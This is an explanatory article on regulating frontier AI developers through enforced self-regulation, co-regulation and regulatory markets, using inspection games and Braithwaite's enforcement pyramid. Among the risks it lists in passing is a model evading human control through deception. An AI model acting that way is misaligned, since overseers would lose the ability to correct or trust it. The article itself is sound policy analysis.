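# Enforced self-regulation, co-regulation and regulatory markets for frontier AI

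## What are enforced self-regulation, co-regulation and regulatory markets?

Enforced self-regulation, co-regulation and regulatory markets are three ways of regulating an industry. In each, private parties write or apply most of the detailed safety rules, while the state keeps the power to inspect, punish or take over when those rules fail. Without this public backstop, all three would amount to firms policing themselves.

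Under enforced self-regulation, each firm must write its own rules, and a public agency approves them, audits the firm's inspectors and punishes breaches. Under co-regulation, the law sets duties, and industry and others draft detailed rules that firms can follow to show that they meet those duties. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private regulators, and firms must buy oversight from one of them.

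Governments have used versions of enforced self-regulation and co-regulation for decades, in mining, aviation, pharmaceuticals and the professions. Regulatory markets are a newer idea. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company that such a market would regulate, first proposed them for AI in a 2019 preprint. Lawmakers and researchers are now considering all three designs as ways to oversee the companies building the most powerful AI systems.

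### Frontier AI and its risks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce software and reason about almost any subject. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so laws set thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its top class, "systemic risk", if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but the Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, since better data or a better algorithm can produce an equally capable model with less computation.

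Regulation of frontier AI is meant to reduce severe risks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, lists the main possibilities: a model might enable a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, flood a society with tailored disinformation, or evade human control through deception. The paper's definition covers models that *could* have such abilities as well as models that do, because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether a model has them. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a model is hard to protect from misuse once it is on the market, and copies can spread quickly. Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation an important first step, but did not expect it to be enough unless government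 helped create the standards and made companies follow them.

### Between voluntary codes and state rules

Regulatory schemes fall along a range, depending on who writes the rules, who checks compliance, who pays and who punishes violations.

At one end is voluntary self-regulation, where the answer to the first three questions is the firm and the answer to the fourth is nobody, or perhaps the firm's customers. The OECD's *Regulatory Alternatives*, a 2002 guide for governments, gives two reasons a firm might still do it. The firm may hope to stave off harsher regulation, and it may gain a better reputation and so more sales. AI governance began at this end. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, cite a count of 634 "soft law" programmes for AI by 2019, meaning principles, guidelines and codes that no government could directly enforce. Safety frameworks also began as voluntary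 documents, in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for, what its thresholds are and what it does when a model crosses them.

Command and control is at the other end. The state writes the rules, employs the inspectors and imposes the fines. Canada's toy regulations show how exact such rules can be. A doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less.

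Most real schemes lie somewhere in between. King, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, find that governments increasingly mix models in digital regulation, setting the objectives themselves and delegating the means, and much of the day-to-day work, to private actors under public oversight. That describes all three designs fairly well, though they differ in what the state delegates and to whom.

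| | Enforced self-regulation | Co-regulation | Regulatory market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the rules?** | Each firm, for itself; an agency approves them or sends them back | Industry and others draft a shared code; the legislature writes the duties behind it | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the requirements |
| **Who checks?** | The firm's own compliance group, which public inspectors audit | It varies: an industry body or a public authority | The private regulator that the firm hires; government audits that regulator |
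| **Who pays?** | Mostly the firm | Firms bear the cost of complying and often lend experts for the drafting; the state pays for its own supervision | The firm buys the service; the state pays for licensing and oversight |
| **Who punishes?** | The state, because breaking the firm's approved rules breaks the law | Traditionally the industry body; under the EU's AI Act, public authorities | The private regulator can fine the firm; government can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence |

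Enforced self-regulation gives the state a larger role than its name suggests. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it as a way of controlling corporate crime (Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*). He wanted courts to punish companies for violating rules that the companies themselves had written. Hadfield and Clark use the term more loosely, for any rule that makes firms assess and manage their own risks, whether or not an agency approves the result. The table uses Braithwaite's narrower meaning, which requires approval. A company that only has to have a safety plan can write a weak one, but an agency that must approve the plan may reject it.

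Co-regulation is the least precise of the three terms. In the version the OECD described in 2002, an industry body usually punishes breaches of its own code, much as a professional association disciplines its members. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, rests on legal duties that public authorities enforce, although signing the code is voluntary.

In a regulatory market, firms choose among regulators. The term can be confused with "market-based regulation", by which economists often mean taxes or tradable permits that put a price on harm and let firms decide how much of it to cause. A regulatory market does not put a price on harm.

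### Too little knowledge, too little authority

The state writes the rules for dolls, but Hadfield and Clark argue that governments have too little technical knowledge to do the same alone for frontier AI. They call this gap the technical deficit. Private bodies might supply the knowledge, but they have too little democratic authority, which Hadfield and Clark call the democratic deficit.

The technical deficit is a lack of detailed requirements for how AI systems must perform. A law can say that an AI system must be fair, robust or under human oversight, but there is no agreed test for any of these qualities comparable to the seven-second flame test. Fairness alone has several statistical definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Governments have hoped that standards bodies, the private organisations that write technical norms for industry, would fill the gap, but these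 bodies have so far mostly produced procedures. The international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to set AI objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but lets the business choose the objectives.

Governments' limited budgets widen the gap. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that overseeing AI systems that act on their own takes deep expertise and costly institutions, which governments are struggling to provide. Braithwaite had the same complaint about ordinary factories. At one Australian drug plant he visited, the parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew when to expect the visit. Braithwaite chose this one plant to make a point, but the difference is probably much greater at an AI company, where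 the people who understand a new model best are the ones who just built it.

Hadfield and Clark report a partial counterexample from China. A Chinese standard for generative AI prescribes the sizes of question banks and the pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Officials can therefore set numerical rules for AI behaviour. It is unknown whether these rules make the systems any better, and a fixed bank of questions is a much easier standard to meet than "cannot help a terrorist". The technical deficit looks more like not knowing which exact rules are worth writing than being unable to write them.

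The democratic deficit arises when governments leave rule-making to people with the technical knowledge they lack. Engineers sit on the technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and most of them work for the companies that will adopt the standards. The public has no right to comment on the drafts and has to buy the published standards; Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards. This matters much more when a committee is choosing a measure of racial bias, which elsewhere is a question for legislators, judges and juries, than when it is settling the shape of screw threads. A similar objection applies to developers' own safety research. Companies spend heavily on testing their models, but managers and boards decide what counts as safe enough.

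The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) records a promise by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission not to use co-regulation or self-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". A newer agreement replaced it in 2016. The AI Act now relies on a code of practice and private standards, although it lists fundamental rights among the things it protects.

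When the concern about frontier AI is catastrophe rather than bias, the democratic objection is mostly about how much risk is acceptable, and much less about which outcomes are bad. Hadfield and Clark concede that some safety questions need no vote. The Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote standards for steam boilers in 1836, and democratic oversight seems unnecessary there because everyone agrees that riverboat boilers should not explode. Everyone also agrees that a chatbot should not help build a biological weapon, but that leaves open how small the chance of disaster must be, and how much delay or lost benefit is worth accepting to make it smaller. These are choices about other people's lives, and the developer has a large financial stake in the answer.

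The three designs supply the missing authority at different points. In Braithwaite's scheme, it comes from an agency checking a firm's draft rules against the legislature's minimum standards, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. In co-regulation, it comes from the statutory duties behind the code. In a regulatory market, it comes from the outcomes that government sets and its decision to grant or withdraw a licence.

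### Rules about outcomes and rules about process

A rule can tell a firm what result to achieve or what steps to take. Outcome-based rules (also called performance-based) name the result and leave the method to the firm. For example, a rule might require a self-driving car company to keep accidents below a certain rate. Process-based rules (also called management-based) require a firm to identify its risks, write a plan for controlling them, and follow and update the plan. Under such rules, American seafood producers map each stage of production, identify where hazards arise and put controls there.

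Outcome rules need a measurable outcome, and the OECD warns that checking compliance gets harder when each firm complies in its own way. Governments often respond by publishing a "safe harbour", a method that counts as compliance for anyone who follows it. Firms and inspectors may then treat that method as the rule, so that in practice firms lose the freedom to choose their own. Process rules are easier to check because an inspector can see whether a plan exists, but a firm can comply by following a poor plan. The OECD recommends process rules where risks are many and complex and where testing the finished product is ineffective or too expensive.

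Frontier AI seems to fit that description rather well. Hadfield and Clark note that nearly all Western AI regulation so far is about process, and they propose regulating outcomes instead. This is easy to picture for self-driving cars or fraudulent bank transactions, because accidents and frauds are frequent enough to count, but regulators can't count catastrophes that have never happened. In Hadfield and Clark's biological weapons example, a licensed testing company would have to justify "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to get weapons help from it, and a government expert group would judge what "high confidence" means. This is an outcome only in a loose sense, because it is an expert's belief about a model. Hadfield and Clark expect specific metrics to come later.

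### Regulators, auditors and other go-betweens

All three designs put, or at least allow, a third party between the state and the firm. In *Theorizing regulatory intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal treat regulation as a relation between a regulator, a target and an intermediary. Intermediaries may offer expertise, help firms implement the rules, monitor firms or vouch for them to the public. An accounting firm can be an intermediary, as can a campaign group that runs a fair-trade label.

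An auditor is an intermediary that compares a firm's conduct with a standard somebody else has written and reports the result. A regulator decides what the firm must do, monitors whether it complies and can impose a penalty. The private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's plan are regulators in this full sense. They would devise their own requirements and testing methods, and could fine their customers under powers that come partly from a contract and partly from the state. Many of the outside bodies that now test AI models are closer to auditors or consultants, because the developer is free to ignore their findings.

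Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal stress in *Enriching the RIT framework* that it matters who selects intermediaries and how. In Braithwaite's model the firm employs its inspectors, while in a regulatory market it chooses among licensed regulators and may switch. Either way, the firm has some say over who monitors it, which could lead to capture. Capture occurs when a regulator, public or private, comes to serve the firms it oversees.

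### Does each side do its part?

When government and developers share the work of regulation, each can spend less on safety because it counts on the other to do it, a pattern called mutual free-riding. Braithwaite heard examples of companies relying on government in this way when he interviewed drug company executives. An Australian executive said that if the company fudged a research result, "it's the job of the Health Department to find that out". An American executive admitted that when colleagues could not agree whether a drug was safe, they sometimes let the Food and Drug Administration decide.

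Braithwaite hoped that making companies write the rules would cure this attitude. It may, but it also gives the state a similar excuse, because an agency that has approved companies' rulebooks can assume the problem is under control. Delegation still requires a capable state. In Colin Scott's account of Braithwaite's work (Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*), a government that oversees self-regulation trusts more but also verifies more, which takes considerable expertise. Hadfield and Clark likewise say that their own plan still needs public money and in-house experts, and that it cannot make up for a lack of political will.

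Any of these designs should therefore be judged by whether it makes both sides do their part. The developer has to spend on safety even where no outsider would notice a shortfall, and the government has to keep the staff, budget and willingness to catch failures and punish them. If an agency approves a careful set of company rules but never inspects the company, only the developer is doing its part. A ministry that writes every rule itself does plenty of work, but may still get the answer the Australian executive gave.

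## How can governments and AI developers each leave safety to the other?

Safety work burdens the side that does it but protects both, so governments and AI developers each have a reason to leave it to the other, even if neither is lazy or dishonest. A small game with invented numbers shows how this works.

### A worked example

A developer and a government each decide whether to pay 4 for safety work. The developer might test its model and protect it from theft, and the government might hire people who can inspect the developer. If neither pays, each expects to lose 6 from accidents and misuse. If only one pays, each expects to lose 3, and if both pay, the expected loss is 0. The table adds each side's payment to its expected loss, with the developer's result first.

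| | Government pays | Government does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pays** | −4, −4 | −7, −3 |
| **Developer does not pay** | −3, −7 | −6, −6 |

If the developer expects the government to pay, it ends at −4 if it pays too and at −3 if it doesn't, so it doesn't pay. If it expects the government not to pay, it ends at −7 if it pays and at −6 if it doesn't, so it still doesn't pay. The government faces the same payoffs and makes the same choice. Each ends at −6, although each would have ended at −4 if both had paid. A payment of 4 prevents losses worth 6, but half of that benefit goes to the other side, and the payer ignores that half. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

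Greater danger does not remove the incentive to leave safety to the other side. If the loss when neither pays rises from 6 to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, a side that expects the other not to pay now prefers to pay, because −7 is better than −10. A side that expects the other to pay still prefers not to. In the stable result, one side pays and ends at −7 while the other ends at −3, so each side gains by convincing the other that it will not or cannot pay. If neither can tell what the other will do, there is also an equilibrium in which each pays three times out of four, so neither pays one time in sixteen.

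### A fine needs someone to impose it

A variant of the first game lets the government fine a developer that neglects safety. The government can impose the fine only if it checks, and the 4 it spends now goes to checking. If the developer expects a check, neglecting safety gives it −3 instead of −4 before any fine, so a fine above 1 makes neglect the worse choice.

But the government has no reason to keep checking. If the developer pays, the government gets −4 by checking and −3 by not checking. If the developer doesn't pay, the government gets −7 by checking and −6 by not checking, assuming the agency can't keep the fines. So the government stops checking, the developer stops paying, and both are back at −6, even if the fine is 100.

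If the cost of checking falls to 2, the government gains by checking whatever the developer does, because a check still reduces the government's own loss by 3. The developer knows that a check is coming, so it pays for safety as long as the fine is above 1. The developer ends at −4 and the government at −2, and neither can do better by changing its own choice.

The penalty must therefore exceed what the developer gains from neglect, and checking must also be worth its cost to the state. If a check finds neglect only half the time, the fine needed doubles from 1 to 2. A legislature can raise a fine by amending a statute, but making checks worthwhile is harder because it takes staff, access to the developer's models and a lasting budget.

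### Inspection games

Game theorists have long studied this kind of problem. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) defines an inspection game as one in which one player decides whether to inspect and the other decides whether to break a rule. In the standard version, inspecting a firm that has complied is a waste of money. In the worked example, however, a check is worth 3 to the government even when the developer has done its work, perhaps because inspectors find things that an honest developer missed.

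That removes the stable outcome. Suppose a check costs the government 2 and is worth 3 to it, but only when it catches neglect, and neglect saves the developer 1. If the developer always complies, the government stops checking. The developer then stops complying, the government starts checking again, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The government is indifferent about checking when the developer neglects safety two times in three, and the developer is indifferent about neglect when the chance of a check times the fine equals 1. With a fine of 2, the government checks half the time. If the fine doubles, the government checks a quarter of the time, and the developer neglects safety as often as before.

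Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, concluded that a larger penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate. In Tsebelis's view, it is a mistake to treat the police as a fixed risk, like the weather, because they are opponents who respond. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reaches the same result in a game between a "solver" and an auditor, where a heavier penalty on the solver makes audits rarer and the solver's good behaviour depends only on what the auditor stands to gain or lose.

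Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen objected that penalties do matter if police can announce a policy and stick to it, as Franckx (2002) recounts in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*. In the example above, with a fine of 4, a government could end the neglect by promising to check slightly more than one time in four and keeping that promise. But it would have to keep checking after inspections stopped finding anything, when a finance ministry is most likely to question the need for them. A law that fixes the number of inspections in advance makes the promise harder to break.

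Franckx's model lets a firm choose among several levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in fines don't affect the firm's behaviour, but large ones can. If an inspection costs the agency more than the agency gains from catching even the worst offender, though, it never inspects and the firm spends nothing on compliance, whatever the fines.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, found much the same for AI, using a model in which users, AI creators and regulators copy whichever of their peers are doing best. When people adopt AI, regulators receive the same funding whether or not they do their job. Enforcement costs them money, so they always do better by neglecting it, however severe the punishment for unsafe creators. Rewarding regulators who catch unsafe creators produced some safe development, provided the AI was not too risky for users. Letting users withhold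 trust from regulators with a bad reputation also worked, as long as regulating did not cost too much. Rewards can backfire, however, as in the title of Andreozzi's paper.

### When the two sides keep meeting

Regulators and firms usually deal with each other more than once, and this can change which choices are in their interest. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a game about air pollution in which an agency can be flexible or strict and a firm can comply or evade. Scholz based two of the outcomes loosely on cases in California and made up the other two. The agency wants to remove more tons of pollution each year, and the firm wants to keep its costs down.

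| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single encounter, whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict. So the firm evades, the agency is strict, and they get 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, when they could have had 100 tons for $2 million by cooperating.

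If the agency and the firm expect to meet again, the agency can play tit for tat. It starts out flexible, turns strict when the firm cheats, and relents when the firm complies again. On Scholz's figures, a firm that keeps evading gains $1 million once and loses $1 million in every later round. Ignoring interest, the firm therefore does at least as well by complying if there is at least an even chance, each time, of another round. Scholz concluded that cooperation needs an enforcement strategy that is both vengeful and forgiving, firms that care about future encounters, and suitable sanctions and costs.

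In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite based their enforcement pyramid, a series of increasingly severe responses, on tit for tat. They thought some firms care about more than money. Braithwaite had seen nursing homes agree to expensive improvements in places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and treating cooperative people as crooks can destroy their goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that tit for tat suits both kinds of firm, since it leaves responsible firms alone and punishes calculating ones. Scholz cites a wartime price official's estimate that about 20 per cent of firms obey any rule, 5 per cent never will, and the other 75 per cent comply if the threat to the 5 per cent is convincing. Such averages are not much help with frontier AI, where there are only a few companies and one incorrigible developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

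This repeated game mostly leaves out neglect by the state. When Scholz's agency stops cooperating, it becomes too harsh, whereas a free-riding government does nothing. The closest case is Ayres and Braithwaite's captured agency. Once such an agency would rather be cheated than fight the firm, it stops retaliating, and the firm can evade indefinitely. An honest agency without the resources to fight would probably behave the same way.

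Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails when a firm that cares only about profit meets the regulator just once. Frontier developers will deal with their regulators many times, but a catastrophe might leave the regulator no chance to retaliate. A company that expects to win or lose the AI race within a few years also has less reason to care how regulators will treat it afterwards.

### What the game leaves out

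The worked example has one developer and one government, and both know the odds. Real developers have competitors, and if safety work delays a developer's model while competitors release theirs, the developer gains far more than 1 by neglecting safety. The fine then has to rise to match. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many of the harms also fall on outsiders. A developer that counts only 1 of the 3 units of harm it could prevent gains 3 by neglecting safety.

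Developers can also free-ride on each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless company could ruin the whole industry, as the accident at Three Mile Island damaged public trust in nuclear power. Every developer would gain from preventing this, but each would rather leave the work to the others. Governments have a similar incentive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that countries benefit when other nations restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantages. A government that fears falling behind also sees any delay to its own companies as a drawback of safety checks.

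Nobody knows the true losses, either. In the example, a check that costs 2 is worth making because it prevents a loss of 3. A government that estimates the prevented loss at 1 will not check, and a developer that knows this has no reason to fear a fine. Two governments with the same budget and equally good intentions could therefore behave differently because they estimate the losses differently.

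Elections have a similar effect, because inspectors cost money this year, while the disaster they prevent might have come ten years later, with someone else in office. A minister who counts only half of a future loss values a check at 1.5, less than its cost of 2. *The AI Risk Spectrum* contrasts the decades of commitment that AI safety needs with the short timescales of politics, and cites the American reporting duty that lapsed with the change of government. Voters can also push governments toward harsher enforcement. Scholz noted that agencies under public pressure after a catastrophe are likely to crack down on every firm, including those that had cooperated.

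### Who has pointed at whom

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety framework to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company had expected some later safeguards to be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone, and had hoped to coordinate with governments by then. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the company's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

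In September the White House put responsibility for AI safety back on the developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay urging companies to slow the development of frontier AI, and OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal, as White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Amodei also wanted an antitrust exemption so that rival companies could discuss safety and coordinate the slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied that companies should make their own products safe, and slow down by themselves if necessary, without bargaining for exemptions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his remarks from Bloomberg in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Later that month President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", as Gold (2026) quotes him in *White House is isolated in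 brushing off AI safety*. By October start-up founders in San Francisco were welcoming the president's calls for the industry to police itself, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*.

These exchanges fit the game, but they are weak evidence that either side spent less on safety because it counted on the other. Anthropic's explanation is mainly about competitors, so it is a better example of rivalry between developers. The companies may also have had other motives for raising the alarm. Experts and former government evaluators in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules.

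In government, Sacks came closest to deferring to the companies when he called safety their basic obligation, but he was willing to accept transparency rules and audits if the auditors were truly independent. Trump had dismissed the idea that runaway AI threatens humanity, so he had no need to rely on developers to prevent it. This neglect comes from a low estimate of the risk, and cheaper checks alone would not fix it.

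Better evidence would come from budgets, for instance if a developer spent less on safety testing after a government institute began testing the same models. The prospect of regulation may also have the opposite effect and lead firms to do more themselves. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, recommends that policymakers use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to get firms to build up their capacity for responsible AI. If firms do respond in that way, some of them prepare for regulation instead of leaving the work to the state. However, most of the studies rely on interviews, and they cover fairness, privacy and other everyday concerns as well as safety, so they may be weak evidence of how a frontier developer budgets for catastrophic risks.

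## How is enforced self-regulation meant to work?

Braithwaite thought companies were usually better placed than governments to catch their own wrongdoing, but no more willing. A company that polices itself voluntarily will stop violations that cost it money and some that cost it nothing, and will tend to ignore the rest. His 1982 plan therefore left most of the work to the company and relied on the threat of prosecution to make it willing.

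### From draft rule to prosecution

A company might try to avoid its duty to write its own rules, so Braithwaite suggested a heavier penalty for having no rules than for breaking them.

After public comment, the agency approves the draft or sends it back, depending on whether it meets a minimum standard that the legislature sets. For coal mines, the legislature might tell officials to reject any rulebook that would not make mines safer than the existing statute did, or to aim to halve deaths and injuries by a given year. It might also base the standard on the safest firms. Westmoreland Coal had 21 injuries that caused missed workdays for every 200,000 hours worked underground, and United States Steel had 3. Five of the twenty largest producers were below 6, so officials could have demanded fewer than 6 from everyone. Nobody can count AI-assisted weapons attacks in this way, but an agency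 with several developers' rulebooks could at least compare them and identify the weakest.

The company then sets up and pays for a compliance unit, a group of inspectors independent of the managers who run production. The unit's head reports to the chief executive or a board committee. Local inspectors depend on their compliance superiors, not the plant manager, for their jobs and bonuses. Government inspectors audit the unit to check that it is independent, how many offenders it caught and what the company did to them. They also make occasional spot checks of their own, and they directly inspect small firms, which cannot afford a compliance unit.

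If managers fix a violation and discipline the people responsible, the compliance unit's report stays private. If they refuse, the compliance director must tell the agency, and a director who hides the refusal is criminally liable. Braithwaite also suggested a signed declaration every quarter that the company had corrected or reported every violation the unit had found.

Keeping the internal unit's reports private is a compromise. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality units. Industry objected that the units would stop being frank with managers if the FDA could read their reports, so the FDA agreed not to ask for them in routine inspections. Braithwaite would let a company keep its reports secret only as long as it followed its unit's advice.

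He expected most managers to give in to the unit rather than explain themselves to a prosecutor. His example was Allied Chemical, which made about $600,000 a year from the pesticide Kepone and paid almost $30 million after polluting the James River with it. The chief executive had not known what Kepone was until the scandal broke. A compliance director with a duty to report would have given the middle managers a reason to act earlier.

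### What Braithwaite had to go on

His best-known figures concern stockbrokers. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45 per cent of its members. In 1969 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, surveyed only 5.5 per cent of the dealers who did not belong to the association. The gap is large, but the figures come from different years and different groups of dealers, and they don't include what the inspections found. They are evidence that delegation can increase inspection, but because they concern a trade body inspecting its members, they are only indirect evidence for a scheme in which each firm inspects itself.

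The interviews with drug companies are more relevant. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff, on finding a batch at 80 per cent strength, would assume a mistake and write down 100, so he slipped weak samples into the tests to see whether they would notice. A medical director who suspected a scientist of running 10 trials and inventing the other 90 could quietly check how many animals and how much of the drug had been taken from the store. A government inspector had no legal power to plant samples and would have found it hard to ask about the animals without raising an alarm. One American company told its staff to answer only the questions that FDA inspectors asked, while its internal inspectors could ask anyone anything. These accounts come from insiders at some of the more reputable firms, so they show what a good compliance unit can do but give little evidence of how one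 would work at a reluctant company forced to create it.

Braithwaite found no complete example of his model, but he found its two halves, company-written rules and company inspection, in different places. Airlines wrote the procedures for each new route, and aviation authorities approved them and punished violations. American mine operators wrote roof-support plans for approval, and a court sent an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to prison for sixty days after a breach of one such plan led to a roof fall that killed a miner. Whether such plans made mines safer overall is a question for later field studies. In the drug laboratories, by contrast, the company did the inspecting but the government had written the rules.

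### Nine weaknesses and his replies

Braithwaite listed nine weaknesses. Four of them matter most for frontier AI.

An agency would have to approve many rulebooks, but Braithwaite argued that rules for one firm are easier to judge than rules for a whole economy, because officials need not imagine how every other industry might exploit them. Mine safety officials could approve most plans in a couple of person-days, though an unusual plan might take thirty. An AI regulator would oversee only a few developers, but nearly all of their plans would be unusual.

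Business might also capture the process more easily. National campaigners will fight a lax national standard but rarely oppose a single factory's permit. Braithwaite answered that the people nearest the danger might care more, and reported that protests by local miners had made officials withdraw their approval of roof plans. He still wanted some limits, such as the maximum level of coal dust, to be national and non-negotiable. His reply works less well for AI, because the people at risk from a dangerous model may live anywhere and have no connection with the company.

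Companies would write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law, and their lawyers would spend longer on the wording than any official could. He admitted he had "no satisfactory answer" to this. He suspected that short rules written for one company would still leave fewer loopholes than long rules written for all companies, but he treated this as an empirical question.

Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most that a compliance unit could never be truly independent. He had seen drug-company units win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first. In some firms only the president could overrule the quality director, and had to do so in writing, which few presidents would risk over one batch. But one batch matters little to a drug company, while releasing a new frontier model may be an AI company's most important decision of the year, so its chief executive has much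 more reason to overrule the compliance unit. Braithwaite also conceded that managers could always make inspectors miserable with bad offices, staff reshuffles and refused travel requests.

The table gives the other five.

| Objection | Braithwaite's reply |
|---|---|
| Approval would cost firms time and paperwork | Reputable firms write rules anyway, and would save by following one rulebook instead of two |
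| Courts might not give private rules the force of law | Courts had already punished breaches of approved plans, and breaches of individual pollution permits could already bring prison |
| Different rules for each firm weaken the moral force of law | Agencies must insist on the common minimum, and more convictions would strengthen the law's authority |
| Corporations would gain power over their employees | They already discipline employees, and an elected government could now veto their rules |
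| Managers cannot command obedience as well as a government can | The approved rules would have the state's authority behind them as well as the firm's |

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite returned to the plan in 1992 and asked what an agency should do when a firm breaks its rules. Their enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. The agency follows a tit-for-tat strategy, moving up the pyramid when the firm resists and back down when it reforms.

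A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Self-regulation is at the bottom, followed by enforced self-regulation, then ordinary regulation in which officials choose when to punish, and finally regulation in which punishment is automatic. If an industry's voluntary codes fail, it should therefore expect enforced self-regulation first, with the threat of stricter regulation if that fails too.

The mild steps need a severe one above them because a firm may save more by delaying than a mild penalty would cost it. Suppose delaying a safety measure saves a firm $1 million a month. If the agency can only send letters, the firm will keep delaying. If letters lead to a fine of $500,000 a month, the firm still gains by delaying. It complies once it believes that the next step is a suspension costing $20 million, and if it believes this from the start, it may comply after the first friendly conversation.

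A severe sanction on its own doesn't work either. Some regulators can only withdraw a licence, and taking a television station off the air for a minor offence is politically impossible. The station knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. An agency needs a range of penalties so that it always has one it could plausibly use. It also needs the power to close a firm, because fines do not stop some managers, who will resist even when it ruins them.

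Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to keep severe penalties in the background. Inspectors who open with threats lose goodwill and get less information from staff. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over a bank but worked by persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns". The study could not measure whether they achieved their goals, so it shows only that great power and a persuasive approach often occur together.

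Braithwaite's list of supportive studies includes *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later review of research on deterring corporate crime. Its main finding was that combinations of measures deterred offending more reliably than single measures. This fits the pyramid, but it also fits other mixtures of inspection, advice and punishment.

### Tripartism and the captured regulator

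Long-term relationships between regulators and firms encourage cooperation, but they also encourage capture and bribery. Agencies that fear corruption often rotate their staff, which also destroys the trust that made cooperation possible. This problem is probably extreme in frontier AI, because there are few developers and the experts who could regulate them often come from those companies.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a third party, an arrangement they called tripartism. A public-interest group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the firm. The group could be self-interested, such as a trade union for workplace safety or perhaps an association of car-rental firms for car quality.

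They used a game to work out when capture does harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the firm and the agency each get 3 if the firm complies and the agency is flexible, and 2 if the firm cheats and the agency is strict. If the firm cheats a flexible agency, the firm gets 4 and the agency 0. If the agency is strict with a firm that complies, the agency gets 4 and the firm 0. Capture means that the agency starts to care about the firm's payoff. In their formula, if the agency gives the firm's payoff a weight of *a*, its own payoff becomes (1 − *a*) times what it was before plus *a* times the firm's.

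| Weight on the firm's result | Agency's payoff facing an honest firm | Agency's payoff facing a cheat | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flexible 3, strict 4 | flexible 0, strict 2 | Is strict with everyone |
| 0.3 | flexible 3, strict 2.8 | flexible 1.2, strict 2 | Rewards honesty and punishes cheating |
| 0.6 | flexible 3, strict 1.6 | flexible 2.4, strict 2 | Lets cheats go |

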